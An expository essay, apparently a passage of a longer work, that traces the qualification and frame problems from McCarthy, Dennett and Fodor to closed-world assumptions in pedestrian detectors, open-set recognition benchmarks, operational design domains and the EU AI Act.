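In 1980, McCarthy went further and doubted that the story of the missionaries and cannibals as a whole could have a probability, which would make it hard to give one to a bridge in that story. He also argued that people think of the normal interpretation, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider such possibilities. They usually do not set up a *sample space* (the set of possible outcomes among which probabilities are divided) that includes bridges or sea monsters, and an outcome outside the sample space cannot have a probability.

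The leak can cover causes that nobody has listed. The car must either start, fail with a listed cause present, or fail with no listed cause present. The immobiliser falls under the third outcome even if nobody has heard of immobilisers. A driver can also prepare for that outcome without knowing what it contains, for example by leaving early enough to catch a bus.

This is a good answer for unlisted causes, but it does not cover unlisted effects. The three outcomes cover only whether the car starts. If the car starts and exhaust fumes get into the cabin, that counts as a success, and a larger leak would not change that. Someone first has to decide which results matter. The reply also leaves open McCarthy's question of how people arrive at the normal interpretation.

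### What a value for the leak would need

To estimate the leak, a car maker would have to record every attempt to start its cars, including the successful ones, and have a mechanic diagnose each failure. If 10 out of 10,000 attempts failed without a listed cause, the estimate would be 0.001. Once mechanics trace some of these failures to immobilisers, the maker can add immobilisers to the list, which makes the leak smaller.

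Without the diagnoses, the task is much harder. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1.59 per cent from one of 1.50 per cent with reasonable confidence would take around 60,000 attempts, even if the probabilities for the battery and the fuel were known exactly.

No number of attempts can show that the leak is zero. If the leak were 0.001, a run of 3,000 attempts without an unlisted failure would still happen about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Such a run is therefore fairly good evidence that the leak is below 0.001. Similar evidence that the leak is below one in a million would take about three million attempts.

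The estimate also depends on where and when the attempts took place. A value measured in a quiet town is too low for a neighbourhood where people put potatoes in tailpipes. Independence can also fail, since a cold night can both drain the battery and freeze something that is not on the list. If the maker starts fitting immobilisers to next year's cars, the leak measured on this year's cars may be too low for them, and no one could tell from this year's records.

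## Robots and a bomb: why relevance cannot be fixed in advance

A program can have a correct rule about potatoes in tailpipes and still fail to apply it when it matters. *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates this difficulty with a story about three robots. Each robot must rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too. It pulls the wagon out in time, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but never concludes that the bomb will come along.

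The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

Their next robot, R2D1, can label each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, each of which it has to put on a list, and then the bomb explodes.

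R2D1 fails because it has to derive each consequence before it can label it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who points out that in a monotonic system a new axiom can only add conclusions. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the useless conclusions in place and add statements that they are useless. The robot will also never finish, because there is no end to the consequences it can derive. If the wheels turn ten times, they turn fewer than eleven times, fewer than twelve, and so on.

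The *philosophical frame problem* is to explain how a person or a machine can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that is irrelevant. It is much wider than the logicians' problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Dennett called the wider problem "the whole pudding", a name he borrowed from Patrick Hayes.

Better knowledge of the world would not save R1D1. Dennett imagines that the robot knows the exact probability of everything it could detect. It believes the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last of these matters, and the robot still has to find it among the others. Dennett concludes that this problem differs from the problem of induction, which is about what to believe on the evidence.

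People usually cope by assuming that other things are equal. Dennett points out that the phrase "other things being equal" is useful because nobody has to say which things it covers. Anyone who could list them would not need the phrase. People who use it treat the list as complete without writing it out, so it works as a closure statement.

Dennett quotes at length McCarthy's story of the missionaries, the cannibals and the bridge, and uses "qualification problem" for the difficulty of designing a system that reliably ignores what it should. McCarthy used the term more narrowly. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy 2000), a later survey, explains it with the preconditions for catching a plane. A rule can easily include the requirement that passengers have a ticket, but the requirement that they wear clothes should stay unstated unless it comes up.

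### Any belief may bear on any other

Which facts matter depends on the robot's purpose as well as its action, so it would not be enough for the designers to list the relevant facts for each action in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

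The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no such list could be safe. In his view, a perceptual system works from its own limited database, so a designer could know in advance what information it will use. Higher thought, by contrast, is described in *Modularity of mind* (Fodor, 1985) as combining information from areas that seem unrelated, as scientific discovery does. His claim, usually called *holism*, is that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. A football result doesn't affect whether a car will start, but it may affect how many people are walking in the road at ten that evening.

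Dennett's story can be changed to make the same point. Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, supposes that the squeaking of the wheels sets off the bomb, which makes the number of times they turn vital. R1D1 was wasting its time on the wheels only because the bomb happened to be of another kind. Even the colour of the walls could matter if someone had painted the room to hide the door.

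Holism by itself makes the list long but not endless. If a robot has a million stored facts and any of them might matter, the list of candidates has a million entries. Combinations make it far longer. Thirty yes-or-no background conditions give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible backgrounds against which an action might succeed or fail. A list of that length is a serious obstacle for a robot that has to deal with a bomb.

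A large memory doesn't have to be slow to search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion pages in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to type in the words, and Fodor found it mysterious how a mind works out that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up.

### Fridgeons

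Fodor had another argument, which is about the words in which people describe change. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on:

fridgeon(x, t) ↔ particle(x, t) ∧ on(fridge, t).

When Fodor switches the refrigerator off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. A mug of tea contains roughly 8 × 10²⁴ molecules of water, so switching the refrigerator off changes at least that many facts about the tea alone.

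This matters because logicians justify the common sense law of inertia by observing that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Suppose a record contains 100 facts and the switch changes one of them, so 99 per cent stay the same. If we add an entry for each of 1,000 particles, recording whether it is a fridgeon, the same switch changes 1,001 facts out of 1,100, or 91 per cent. It is now false that most things stay the same, although nothing about the kitchen is different.

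The single formula above covers all fridgeons, so representing them in logic is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the difficulty as metaphysical, a matter of finding the principle that allows us to leave fridgeons out when we count. It compares the puzzle to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word he defined to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". Circumscription similarly depends on the choice of predicates.

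If there is no limit on the predicates, the lists never end. A cup three metres from the refrigerator is within four metres of a running refrigerator, within five metres of one, within six, and so on. If that is the only refrigerator, switching it off makes all these statements false. Preconditions multiply in the same way. A rowing boat can cross a river only if its hull has no hole wider than a centimetre, none wider than half a centimetre, none wider than a quarter, and so on.

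But these extra entries are harmless, because one entry settles them all. If the hull has no hole, it has no hole of any particular width. So a natural remedy is to list only basic predicates and leave out any we can define from them. Goodman's puzzle is a problem for this remedy too, because definitions can run in both directions. For any particle p in the refrigerator door, we can define "the refrigerator is on" as "p is a fridgeon". Logic alone does not favour either starting point, so someone has to choose. But the choice hardly affects the length of the list, since one entry is enough either way.

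The immobiliser that the programmers had never heard of is a harder case. They can't define it in terms of "charged" and "fuelled", and no number of entries about batteries and fuel will show whether the car has one. Fodor's fridgeon example shows that a list of conditions can be complete only relative to a vocabulary. Whether a particular vocabulary leaves out something that will stop the car depends on facts about cars, which the example doesn't supply.

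### Bounded problems and common sense

In practice, people often fix the vocabulary by deciding what to consider before they start. McCarthy called the result a *bounded informatic situation*. Astronomers who calculate a comet's path with Newton's theory of gravity usually leave out the gas that escapes from the comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. If these turn out to matter, the astronomers have to make a new theory. Mycin, an early medical program, had terms for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for doctors or events in time. It also had no term for patients, because it only ever considered one.

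He contrasted this with the *common sense informatic situation*, the one people are ordinarily in. Nothing limits in advance which facts are relevant, and it may not even be clear which kinds of phenomena to consider. McCarthy thought any machine we could build would face the same limits, since it too could observe only part of the world.

McCarthy's example is an exam question about using a barometer to find the height of a building. The examiner expects students to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. He added that there may be still more solutions. A list of solutions described only in terms of air pressure would contain one method and would look complete.

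Whoever sets up a bounded problem makes a closure statement, which limits what can matter. McCarthy complained that many AI textbooks and articles rely on such a statement without mentioning it. For example, three digits can represent the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by counting missionaries, cannibals and boats. Suppose there is one oar on each bank, and the boat can carry one person with one oar but needs both oars to carry two. The digits have no place for an oar, so somebody has to redesign the whole representation. McCarthy wanted theories to have *elaboration tolerance*, meaning that people can extend them by adding sentences. This makes an omission easier to repair once somebody has noticed it.

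### Cases that no definition foresees

Even when a vocabulary has all the right headings, it can be unclear what falls under each one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann made this point in a 1945 paper on verifiability. He claimed that most empirical terms have an *open texture*, meaning that no definition of them covers every possible case. Suppose that the animal next door looks like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our definition of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one, because nobody had thought of such an animal. Waismann thought that scientific terms have the same gap. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold but also give off a new kind of radiation.

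Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, and we could fix that by deciding how many grains make a heap. But new rules can't remove open texture, because they only deal with doubts somebody has already had. He also thought descriptions of real things are never complete. However much he wrote about his own right hand, he could always add further detail, whereas the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely.

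McCarthy's *approximate concepts* are similar, though no influence is documented. Nobody has defined exactly which rocks and ice belong to Mount Everest. Two geographers working separately would probably draw different boundaries, and McCarthy allowed that there may be no fact about which of them is right. Even so, it is definite that people first climbed the mountain in 1953.

The Everest example shows that open texture can prove only so much, because a term can have unsettled cases that never arise or that make no difference when they do. The makers of a pedestrian detector may never have to decide about a cat the size of a house, but they do have to decide about a person on an electric scooter, and the meaning of "pedestrian" did not settle that case before scooters appeared.

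### The complaint that philosophers changed the subject

Hayes, who had posed the original frame problem with McCarthy, objected to how philosophers used the name. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the loosest and grandest of the reinterpretations and report Hayes's retort that Fodor did not know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, more politely proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and finding another for the general one, perhaps Drew McDermott's term, "the prediction problem".

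Lormand argues for separating the two. He imagines a computer whose only job is to report as many effects of an event as it can. Every effect is relevant to that job, so the computer never has to set irrelevant effects aside. But it still has to work out that the wagon keeps its colour when somebody pulls it, preferably without a separate axiom for every such fact. It therefore faces the narrow problem but not Dennett's.

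This is a good reason to use two names, and not to fault the logicians' solutions for failing to deal with relevance, which they were never meant to address. But even if the complaint is right, the list of relevant conditions may still be endless, and an agent may still need it. McCarthy clearly took this wider difficulty seriously, since his account of common sense describes it.

### Skilled agents who never face the list

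The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the designers went wrong at the start by giving the robots a store of facts to search. He argued that rules for choosing the relevant facts lead to a regress, because each rule needs another to determine when to use it. For example, a program must recognise a face before it can recognise two dots in a picture as eyes. To recognise the face, it must distinguish relevant features such as hair from shadows, which requires a wider context, such as a home, where it can expect to find faces. It must recognise the home by its relevant features too.

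Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger's descriptions of everyday activity. A carpenter does not usually consult a description of the hammer while hammering. On this view, a skill is a readiness to deal with whatever normally comes up in a certain kind of situation, and a skilled person responds to what matters without first selecting it from a list.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, largely accepts this diagnosis but asks how a physical machine could have such a readiness. Within one context, he suggests, a machine can rely on special-purpose mechanisms that respond only to certain features of their surroundings. A very simple example is the float valve in a toilet cistern, which responds to the water level and never has to filter out the colour of the bathroom walls. Moving between contexts is harder because new ones keep arising, so Wheeler proposes systems whose parts continuously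 influence one another, so that the way the whole system works can change with the situation.

Both philosophers argue that the agent doesn't need such a list, though neither denies that the list is endless. Wheeler writes of an indeterminate number of possible contexts, and he describes the attempt to represent everything that gives a situation its meaning as prohibitively difficult and perhaps infinite. He thinks so many AI programs worked without solving the problem because their designers chose nearly closed worlds, in which they could identify every context and everything that might be relevant in it.

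The float valve works without a list, but it can still fail because of something a list would have left out. If a toy boat gets wedged under the float, the valve stays shut while the cistern is empty. Human skills are far more flexible, but Dreyfus's definition also refers to what *normally* comes up. Although the valve works without any information about the bathroom walls, an engineer who has to show that it will work in every bathroom has to argue that nothing about the walls matters.

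### Rules of thumb

Other philosophers and AI researchers think that good heuristics, or rules of thumb, are enough. Lormand shows how such heuristics could have saved Dennett's robots. R1D1 begins with its plan and deduces whatever follows, like someone who wanders through a maze from the entrance. It would do better to work backward from its goal as well.

1. *Start from the goal.* The battery will be safe if it is far from the bomb, so the positions of the battery and the bomb are relevant.
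2. *Look for effects of the plan on those positions.* One rule in memory is that whatever is on a wagon rides along when the wagon rolls.
3. *Check the facts that this rule mentions.* The battery and the bomb are both on the wagon, so they will leave the room together, and the robot needs another plan.

The robot never considers the walls. Lormand suggests that when a memory holds too many rules to check, the rules should be tried in order, starting with the most reliable, the most likely to apply or the most often useful. A robot would then assume that nobody has tied the bomb to the doorknob, because that rarely happens.

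Fodor replied that this leaves open which heuristics to use. Wheeler turns the reply into a dilemma. If the robot picks its heuristics to suit the situation, it must already be able to tell what is relevant. If it uses the same ones everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what they leave out will be irrelevant. Lormand answers that ranking rules by reliability is a general method, and that the actual rankings have to come from experience or from the sciences of each subject. He thinks AI researchers can fairly leave the content to others. That is a reasonable defence of AI research, but a safety engineer has to get the content right, including whether this type of bomb reacts to squeaking.

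McDermott defended heuristics on the grounds that people also make mistakes, and often fail to foresee consequences they had all the information to work out. The thesis *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* goes further, arguing that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality nobody could meet and that it should be replaced with an achievable one. Fodor had asked how a robot could ever be completely confident that it had not overlooked something important. If people cannot be completely confident of this either, they do not need that confidence to succeed in making tea. Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions of the frame problem, and links much of the controversy over whether it affects human thinking to tractability, meaning whether a mind that works by computation could finish its reasoning in a practical amount of time.

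Like Dreyfus, the defenders of heuristics can accept that the list is endless, because they deny that an agent has to go through it. Their case is strong where mistakes do little harm and soon become visible. Dennett's example is someone making a sandwich at midnight. He suspects that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. He thinks a robot in the kitchen should at least be surprised if somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf. For that, it needs no rule about glue, because it only has to expect the glass to come up when it lifts. But it finds out about the glue by pulling at the glass, much as R1 found out about the bomb.

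## A pedestrian detector: where closure enters a trained system and its data

Engineers train a car's pedestrian detector beforehand on images that people have labelled, because the car cannot safely learn by trial and error, as a kitchen robot can when it pulls at a glass and finds it glued down. The engineers rely on closure statements about the classes the detector can report, the attributes that describe the images, and the conditions in which the car will drive.

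### Scores that must sum to one

Suppose a program sorts whatever the camera sees into three classes: pedestrian, cyclist and car. For each object it calculates three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a higher number means a better match with that class. A function called *softmax* then turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)),

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the three numbers are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The scores are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They sum to one whatever the camera sees.

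Suppose there is a mattress on the road. The program has no class for mattresses, but it still has to divide the full score among its three classes. If the numbers are 2, 1 and 0, the program classifies the mattress as a pedestrian with a score of 0.67.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, so a poor match can still produce a high score. If the mattress matches nothing well and the numbers are −8, −9 and −10, the scores are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores compare the known classes with one another, so they can't show that none of them fits. Abrecht and colleagues warn that softmax scores are not the probability that a prediction is correct, since they assume a "closed world" with a fixed set of classes.

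The closure statement here is that everything in front of the camera is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car. An object from a missing class is therefore wrongly identified as one of these three, which is a false yes, whereas a flight missing from Reiter's timetable leads to a false no.

The wrong label is sometimes harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that tells drivers to stop but was missing from the training data. If the detector takes it for another sign that also means stop, the car stops anyway. Mistaking the rider of an electric scooter for a pedestrian is riskier. The car may brake, but it may also misjudge where the rider is going to be. In two seconds, someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres, while someone riding at 20 km/h covers about 11.

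### When the detector reports nothing

Most deployed detectors still use a fixed list of classes, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026). But a detector also has to find objects before it can label them, and it discards any candidate that scores below a threshold. The mattress may therefore get no label at all. Training encourages this by rewarding the detector for finding the listed classes and ignoring everything else.

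In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained detectors of several designs on either road scenes or everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, then tested them on images that contained only other kinds. They added various methods for recognising unknown objects. When the new objects resembled the known ones, as a fox resembles a dog, the methods correctly identified about 14 per cent of them. For the detectors trained on road scenes, whose test objects were the least familiar, some methods identified about 3 per cent and the better ones about 9 per cent. On average, the detectors ignored most unknown objects instead of mislabelling them.

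This is much closer to Reiter's rule. Car planning software that relies only on the detector treats the road as clear wherever the detector reports nothing.

A test can miss such omissions too. On one test set in an older benchmark, one detector found no objects in 59 per cent of the images. The usual measures covered only the objects it reported, so those images did not affect the result. Montoya and colleagues added measures that count ignored objects, but these rely on a closure statement about the test's own labels, namely that people have labelled every object in the images. If a detector finds an unknown object that nobody labelled, the measures count the correct detection as a mistake.

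### Open-set recognition

In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed *open-set recognition*, in which a model has to recognise the classes it was trained on and reject anything else. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) explains their definition as an attempt to keep two risks low. One is the risk of getting the training examples wrong. The other comes from *open space*, the region far from all the training examples. A model that extends "pedestrian" deep into open space will give that label to things unlike any pedestrian it was trained on.

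A simple approach is to reject any object whose highest softmax score is below a threshold such as 0.9. This catches the mattress that scored 0.67. But if the network outputs 6, 1 and 0 for another mattress before softmax, the highest score is 0.99, and the mattress passes as a pedestrian. Other methods therefore also check how closely an object resembles the training examples.

Scheirer and colleagues also defined a measure of how open a task is. Let T be the number of classes in training, R the number the model has to recognise, and E the number that occur in testing. Then

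openness = 1 − √(2T / (R + E)).

If all three numbers are 3, the openness is zero and the task is closed. Adding seven unknown classes to the test raises E to 10 and the openness to 1 − √(6/13), or about 0.32. This calculation requires knowing E. A test's designers can count its classes, but nobody can count the classes of object on a road, and it isn't even clear whether a sofa and an armchair would be one class or two.

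Training on much more data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on images and text from across the internet were still vulnerable to unknown classes. Newer models may do better, but a model that has to choose from a list of names will choose wrongly when the right name is missing.

A test on real roads shows how hard it is to reject unknown objects without also rejecting known ones. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) drove a car with a laser scanner and six cameras through 52 scenes, in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They collected 12,661 laser scans, each a cloud of points. A model has to assign every point to one of 19 known classes, such as road, car or person, or mark it as unknown. The models were trained only on known classes, but the test scenes also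 contained unknown objects, including cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts.

The score for each class was the *intersection over union*, which is the number of points the model correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that belonged to it or were assigned to it. A perfect score is 100 per cent. These are the results for the best of the six models.

| Task | Score |
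|---|---|
| Known classes, in scenes without unknown objects | 58.35% |
| Known classes, in the test scenes, with no option to reject | 40.99% |
| Known classes, in the test scenes, with the option to reject | 22.98% |
| Unknown objects, in the test scenes | 1.07% |

The last figure does not mean that the model missed 99 per cent of the unknown objects. Yan and colleagues had set the threshold for rejection so that the model would catch 95 per cent of the unknown points in a separate set of scenes. The low score probably comes mostly from false alarms. When they chose a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unknown points in the test scenes themselves, the model also rejected 32.66 per cent of the known ones. Suppose that 4 points in 1,000 belong to unknown objects. At these rates, the model would catch 3.8 of them and wrongly reject about 325 others, for a score of

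3.8 / (4 + 325) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

A car can't brake for a third of everything around it. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more of the unknown objects.

These results are for laser scans, and a camera-based pedestrian detector might do better or worse. The test objects were also unknown to the models but not to the people running the test. Yan and colleagues placed some on or beside the road and came across others while driving, and people labelled them all. The test therefore shows how models handle unfamiliar objects that somebody chose or happened to find.

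The drop from 58.35 to 40.99 per cent is a different problem because it concerns the known classes. Yan and colleagues attribute it to changes in the surroundings and in how things look. Rejecting unknown objects would not help with a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in an unusual setting, since the correct label is still "pedestrian". The detector needs training data from such settings, and engineers have to describe the settings to plan for them.

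### Ten attributes, then an eleventh

Suppose a team describes its pedestrian images by ten attributes: time of day, weather, type of road, distance, viewing angle, walking speed, height, posture, how much of the person is hidden, and background. If each attribute has five values, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

With great effort, the team collects one image for each. Someone then suggests that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes might matter too. With five colours, the number of combinations rises to

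5¹¹ = 48,828,125.

The existing images fill only a fifth of the new table and leave 39,062,500 cells empty. Nobody could have found this gap from the old table, because it has no column for clothing colour. All of its 9,765,625 cells would be full even if everyone in the images wore dark clothes.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes a similar real case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently, nobody had trained it on images of rainy days or roadworks, where people often wear yellow.

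The team in the example might have avoided this failure without thinking of clothes. Its table has a column for weather, and anyone who photographs pedestrians on real rainy streets will probably photograph some yellow raincoats. This is a good reason to record in the real world, as Abrecht and colleagues advise. Adding artificial rain to images taken on dry days would fill the same cells, but the pedestrians would still be dressed for dry weather.

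Engineers can shorten the table by covering every *pair* of values instead of every combination. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. Each image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images could be enough to show each one once, though training would need many more. An eleventh attribute adds 250 pairs of values. This method can miss failures that only occur when three or more values come together, and it can't cover an attribute that nobody listed.

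Koopman gives an example in which the missing attribute changes what the car should do. In one scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. If a table has columns only for people, poles and stop signs, both scenes go into the same cell. The table needs another column for whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

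When somebody does suggest an attribute, the team can check whether it matters. For example, it can sort the images in one cell by clothing colour and compare how often the detector fails for each colour. If the detector misses 2 per cent of people in dark clothes and 20 per cent of those in yellow, colour clearly belongs in the table. But the team can only make this comparison if the images include people in yellow.

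Engineers can sometimes find such gaps without naming an attribute first. Bogdoll's dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), compares two models that learned in different ways to tell moving objects from static ones in laser scans. Where the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so an engineer can examine those scenes even if nobody has labelled them. Most of the failures found this way were in scenes that seemed normal. An engineer who looks at enough of these scenes may notice a condition that nobody had listed. The comparison cannot reveal a condition that causes both models to make the same mistake, or one that has not yet occurred in any recording.

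### Can the data define the domain?

The operational design domain is supposed to determine which attributes matter. Abrecht and colleagues describe it as a distribution over a set W of properties of the world, so it includes how often conditions such as rain or roadworks occur. What the camera records depends on these properties. If clothing colour is not in W, data can match the declared domain perfectly without including anyone in yellow. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the properties that belong in W, so they regard any declared domain as a coarse approximation.

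They also point out that engineers use deep learning because some tasks are too hard to specify. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, but a detector can learn them from enough labelled images. However, there is then no full specification to check the images against.

Another approach is to derive the domain from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable. For any new condition x, the i-th record contributes a value αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is high if x is close to that record. With N records, the combined value is

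α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If only two records are close enough to count, and they contribute 0.6 and 0.5, then α(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set using records they had held back.

They tested the method on a system that, like VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and whose correct domain they already knew. They used 622,110 records and a threshold meant to exclude at most 10 per cent of valid records. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain. However, it accepted only 59.2 per cent of the conditions that were inside, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

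This use of closure is cautious because any condition that is not close to a record counts as outside the domain, so a gap in the records makes the permitted domain smaller. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes valid conditions that are absent from the data. They also warn that it includes any unsafe conditions in the data, so somebody still has to show that the system is safe inside the domain.

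The caution applies only to the recorded variables, since the method starts with a fixed set of dimensions. If no variable records a third aircraft nearby, an encounter with one can be at the same point as an earlier flight without one, and the method accepts it. A gap within the recorded variables leads the method to reject a condition that may be safe, but a missing variable can lead it to accept an unsafe one. Deriving the domain from data is therefore more useful for setting the limits of known variables than for finding out which variables matter.

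### What standards and the law require

The official texts do not require anyone to prove that every relevant condition is in the data. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the system is broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a person. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use, partly to find new risks as the world changes. The standard therefore treats the list of scenarios as unfinished.

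ISO/PAS 8800 calls for complete data but, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain it, "complete" means covering an input space that somebody has already defined.

The European Union's AI Act uses the strongest language. Article 10(3) requires the data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's 2021 draft required error-free, complete data without that qualification. If premise 4 of the open-world argument is true, no company could have proved that it met the draft requirement. Under the final text, a company has to show how hard it tried, and it measures completeness against a purpose it stated itself.

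Article 10 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in an ordinary car, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain other EU laws, including those on the approval of motor vehicles, from most of the Act. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes new rules under the vehicle laws. Article 10 could apply directly to the same detector if a city mounted it on a pole to control traffic lights, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management.

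These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Did the engineers take their terms from logic?

Reiter presented the names "open world assumption" and "closed world assumption" as his own choice. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* reprints the abstract of his talk at a November 1977 workshop in Toulouse, which introduces the names with the words "which we in this paper refer to as". Engineers who use these names today may have taken them from Reiter, directly or indirectly, or may be using ordinary English words.

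Bogdoll's dissertation has a section on closed and open worlds in driving. It explains that a closed view takes a given set of categories to be complete, and it cites Reiter's paper for the closed-world assumption in logic. This shows that one engineer connected the two ideas, but not that the whole field got the term from Reiter, since the dissertation appeared 47 years after his paper.

Other engineers use the words without citing Reiter. Montoya and colleagues write that developers usually train detectors under a "closed-world assumption", and Abrecht and colleagues contrast a closed world with the open one in which cars drive, but neither paper includes him in its references. Researchers in computer vision tend to trace the problem to their own field. *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (2022), for example, credits Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal definition of open-set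 recognition, and Bendale and colleagues with *open-world recognition*, in which a model also learns the new classes over time. A missing citation is weak evidence that an idea arose independently, because people may stop citing the source of a familiar term.

There is no such link to McCarthy, because Bogdoll, Montoya and colleagues, and Abrecht and colleagues do not cite him. Like his work, theirs is about conditions that nobody can finish listing, but their references provide no evidence that they took the idea from the qualification problem.

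## Does the argument carry over from preconditions to training data?

Even without a documented link to McCarthy, the same reasoning may apply to both a boat and a pedestrian detector. To check, we can write the reasoning out as a proof and see what it requires.

### A list does not entail that it is complete

Let K be the known facts about one attempt to cross a river, and let P(z) mean that z prevents the crossing. Suppose that K only describes what is *enough* to prevent it. Each fact in K then either leaves P out altogether or has the form

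∀z (C(z) → P(z)),

where C is a condition that does not involve P. For example, every large hole in the hull prevents the crossing. Someone uses these facts to draw up a list of obstacles. The closure statement is that nothing off the list prevents the crossing.

1. Take a model of K that contains at least one thing, d, that is not on the list.
2. Change the model in a single respect, so that d prevents the crossing too.
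3. The facts that leave P out are still true, because nothing they describe has changed.
4. The other facts are still true as well. C applies to the same things as before, and whatever prevented the crossing still prevents it.
5. The changed model is therefore also a model of K, and in it something off the list prevents the crossing. So K does not entail the closure statement.

Step 1 requires only one thing that is not on the list, such as the river. If K ruled out the existence of anything else, it would already contain a closure statement about what exists.

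The proof is the same however many obstacles are listed, so it supports premise 4 of the open-world argument on the closure reading. It fails if K includes a fact that rules out obstacles, such as "nothing stops a boat that has passed inspection". But that is a closure statement about inspected boats, and somebody needs a reason to believe it. A successful crossing on Monday also rules out obstacles to that crossing, but we can still add an obstacle on Tuesday without contradicting Monday's record.

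### The same proof for a detector

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the term *triggering condition* for a condition on the road that exposes a weakness in the system. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies the term to trained models. Known triggering conditions are inputs that engineers know will reveal a weakness. Unknown ones are inputs that nobody considered in training or testing, perhaps because somebody judged a feature irrelevant.

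| Crossing a river | Detecting pedestrians |
|---|---|
| The boat reaches the other bank | The detector reports the pedestrian |
| Obstacle | Triggering condition |
| Facts about what is enough to stop a boat | Known failures and their causes |
| "Nothing else prevents the crossing" | "No other condition makes the detector miss people" |
| Predicates such as "leaky" | Attributes such as weather and distance |

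Suppose a team has its images, its test results and a list of known triggering conditions. Suppose also that the detector misses people with foil blankets round their shoulders, a condition that isn't on the list. As long as nobody in the images wears one, everything in the team's records is still true, so the records do not entail that the list is complete.

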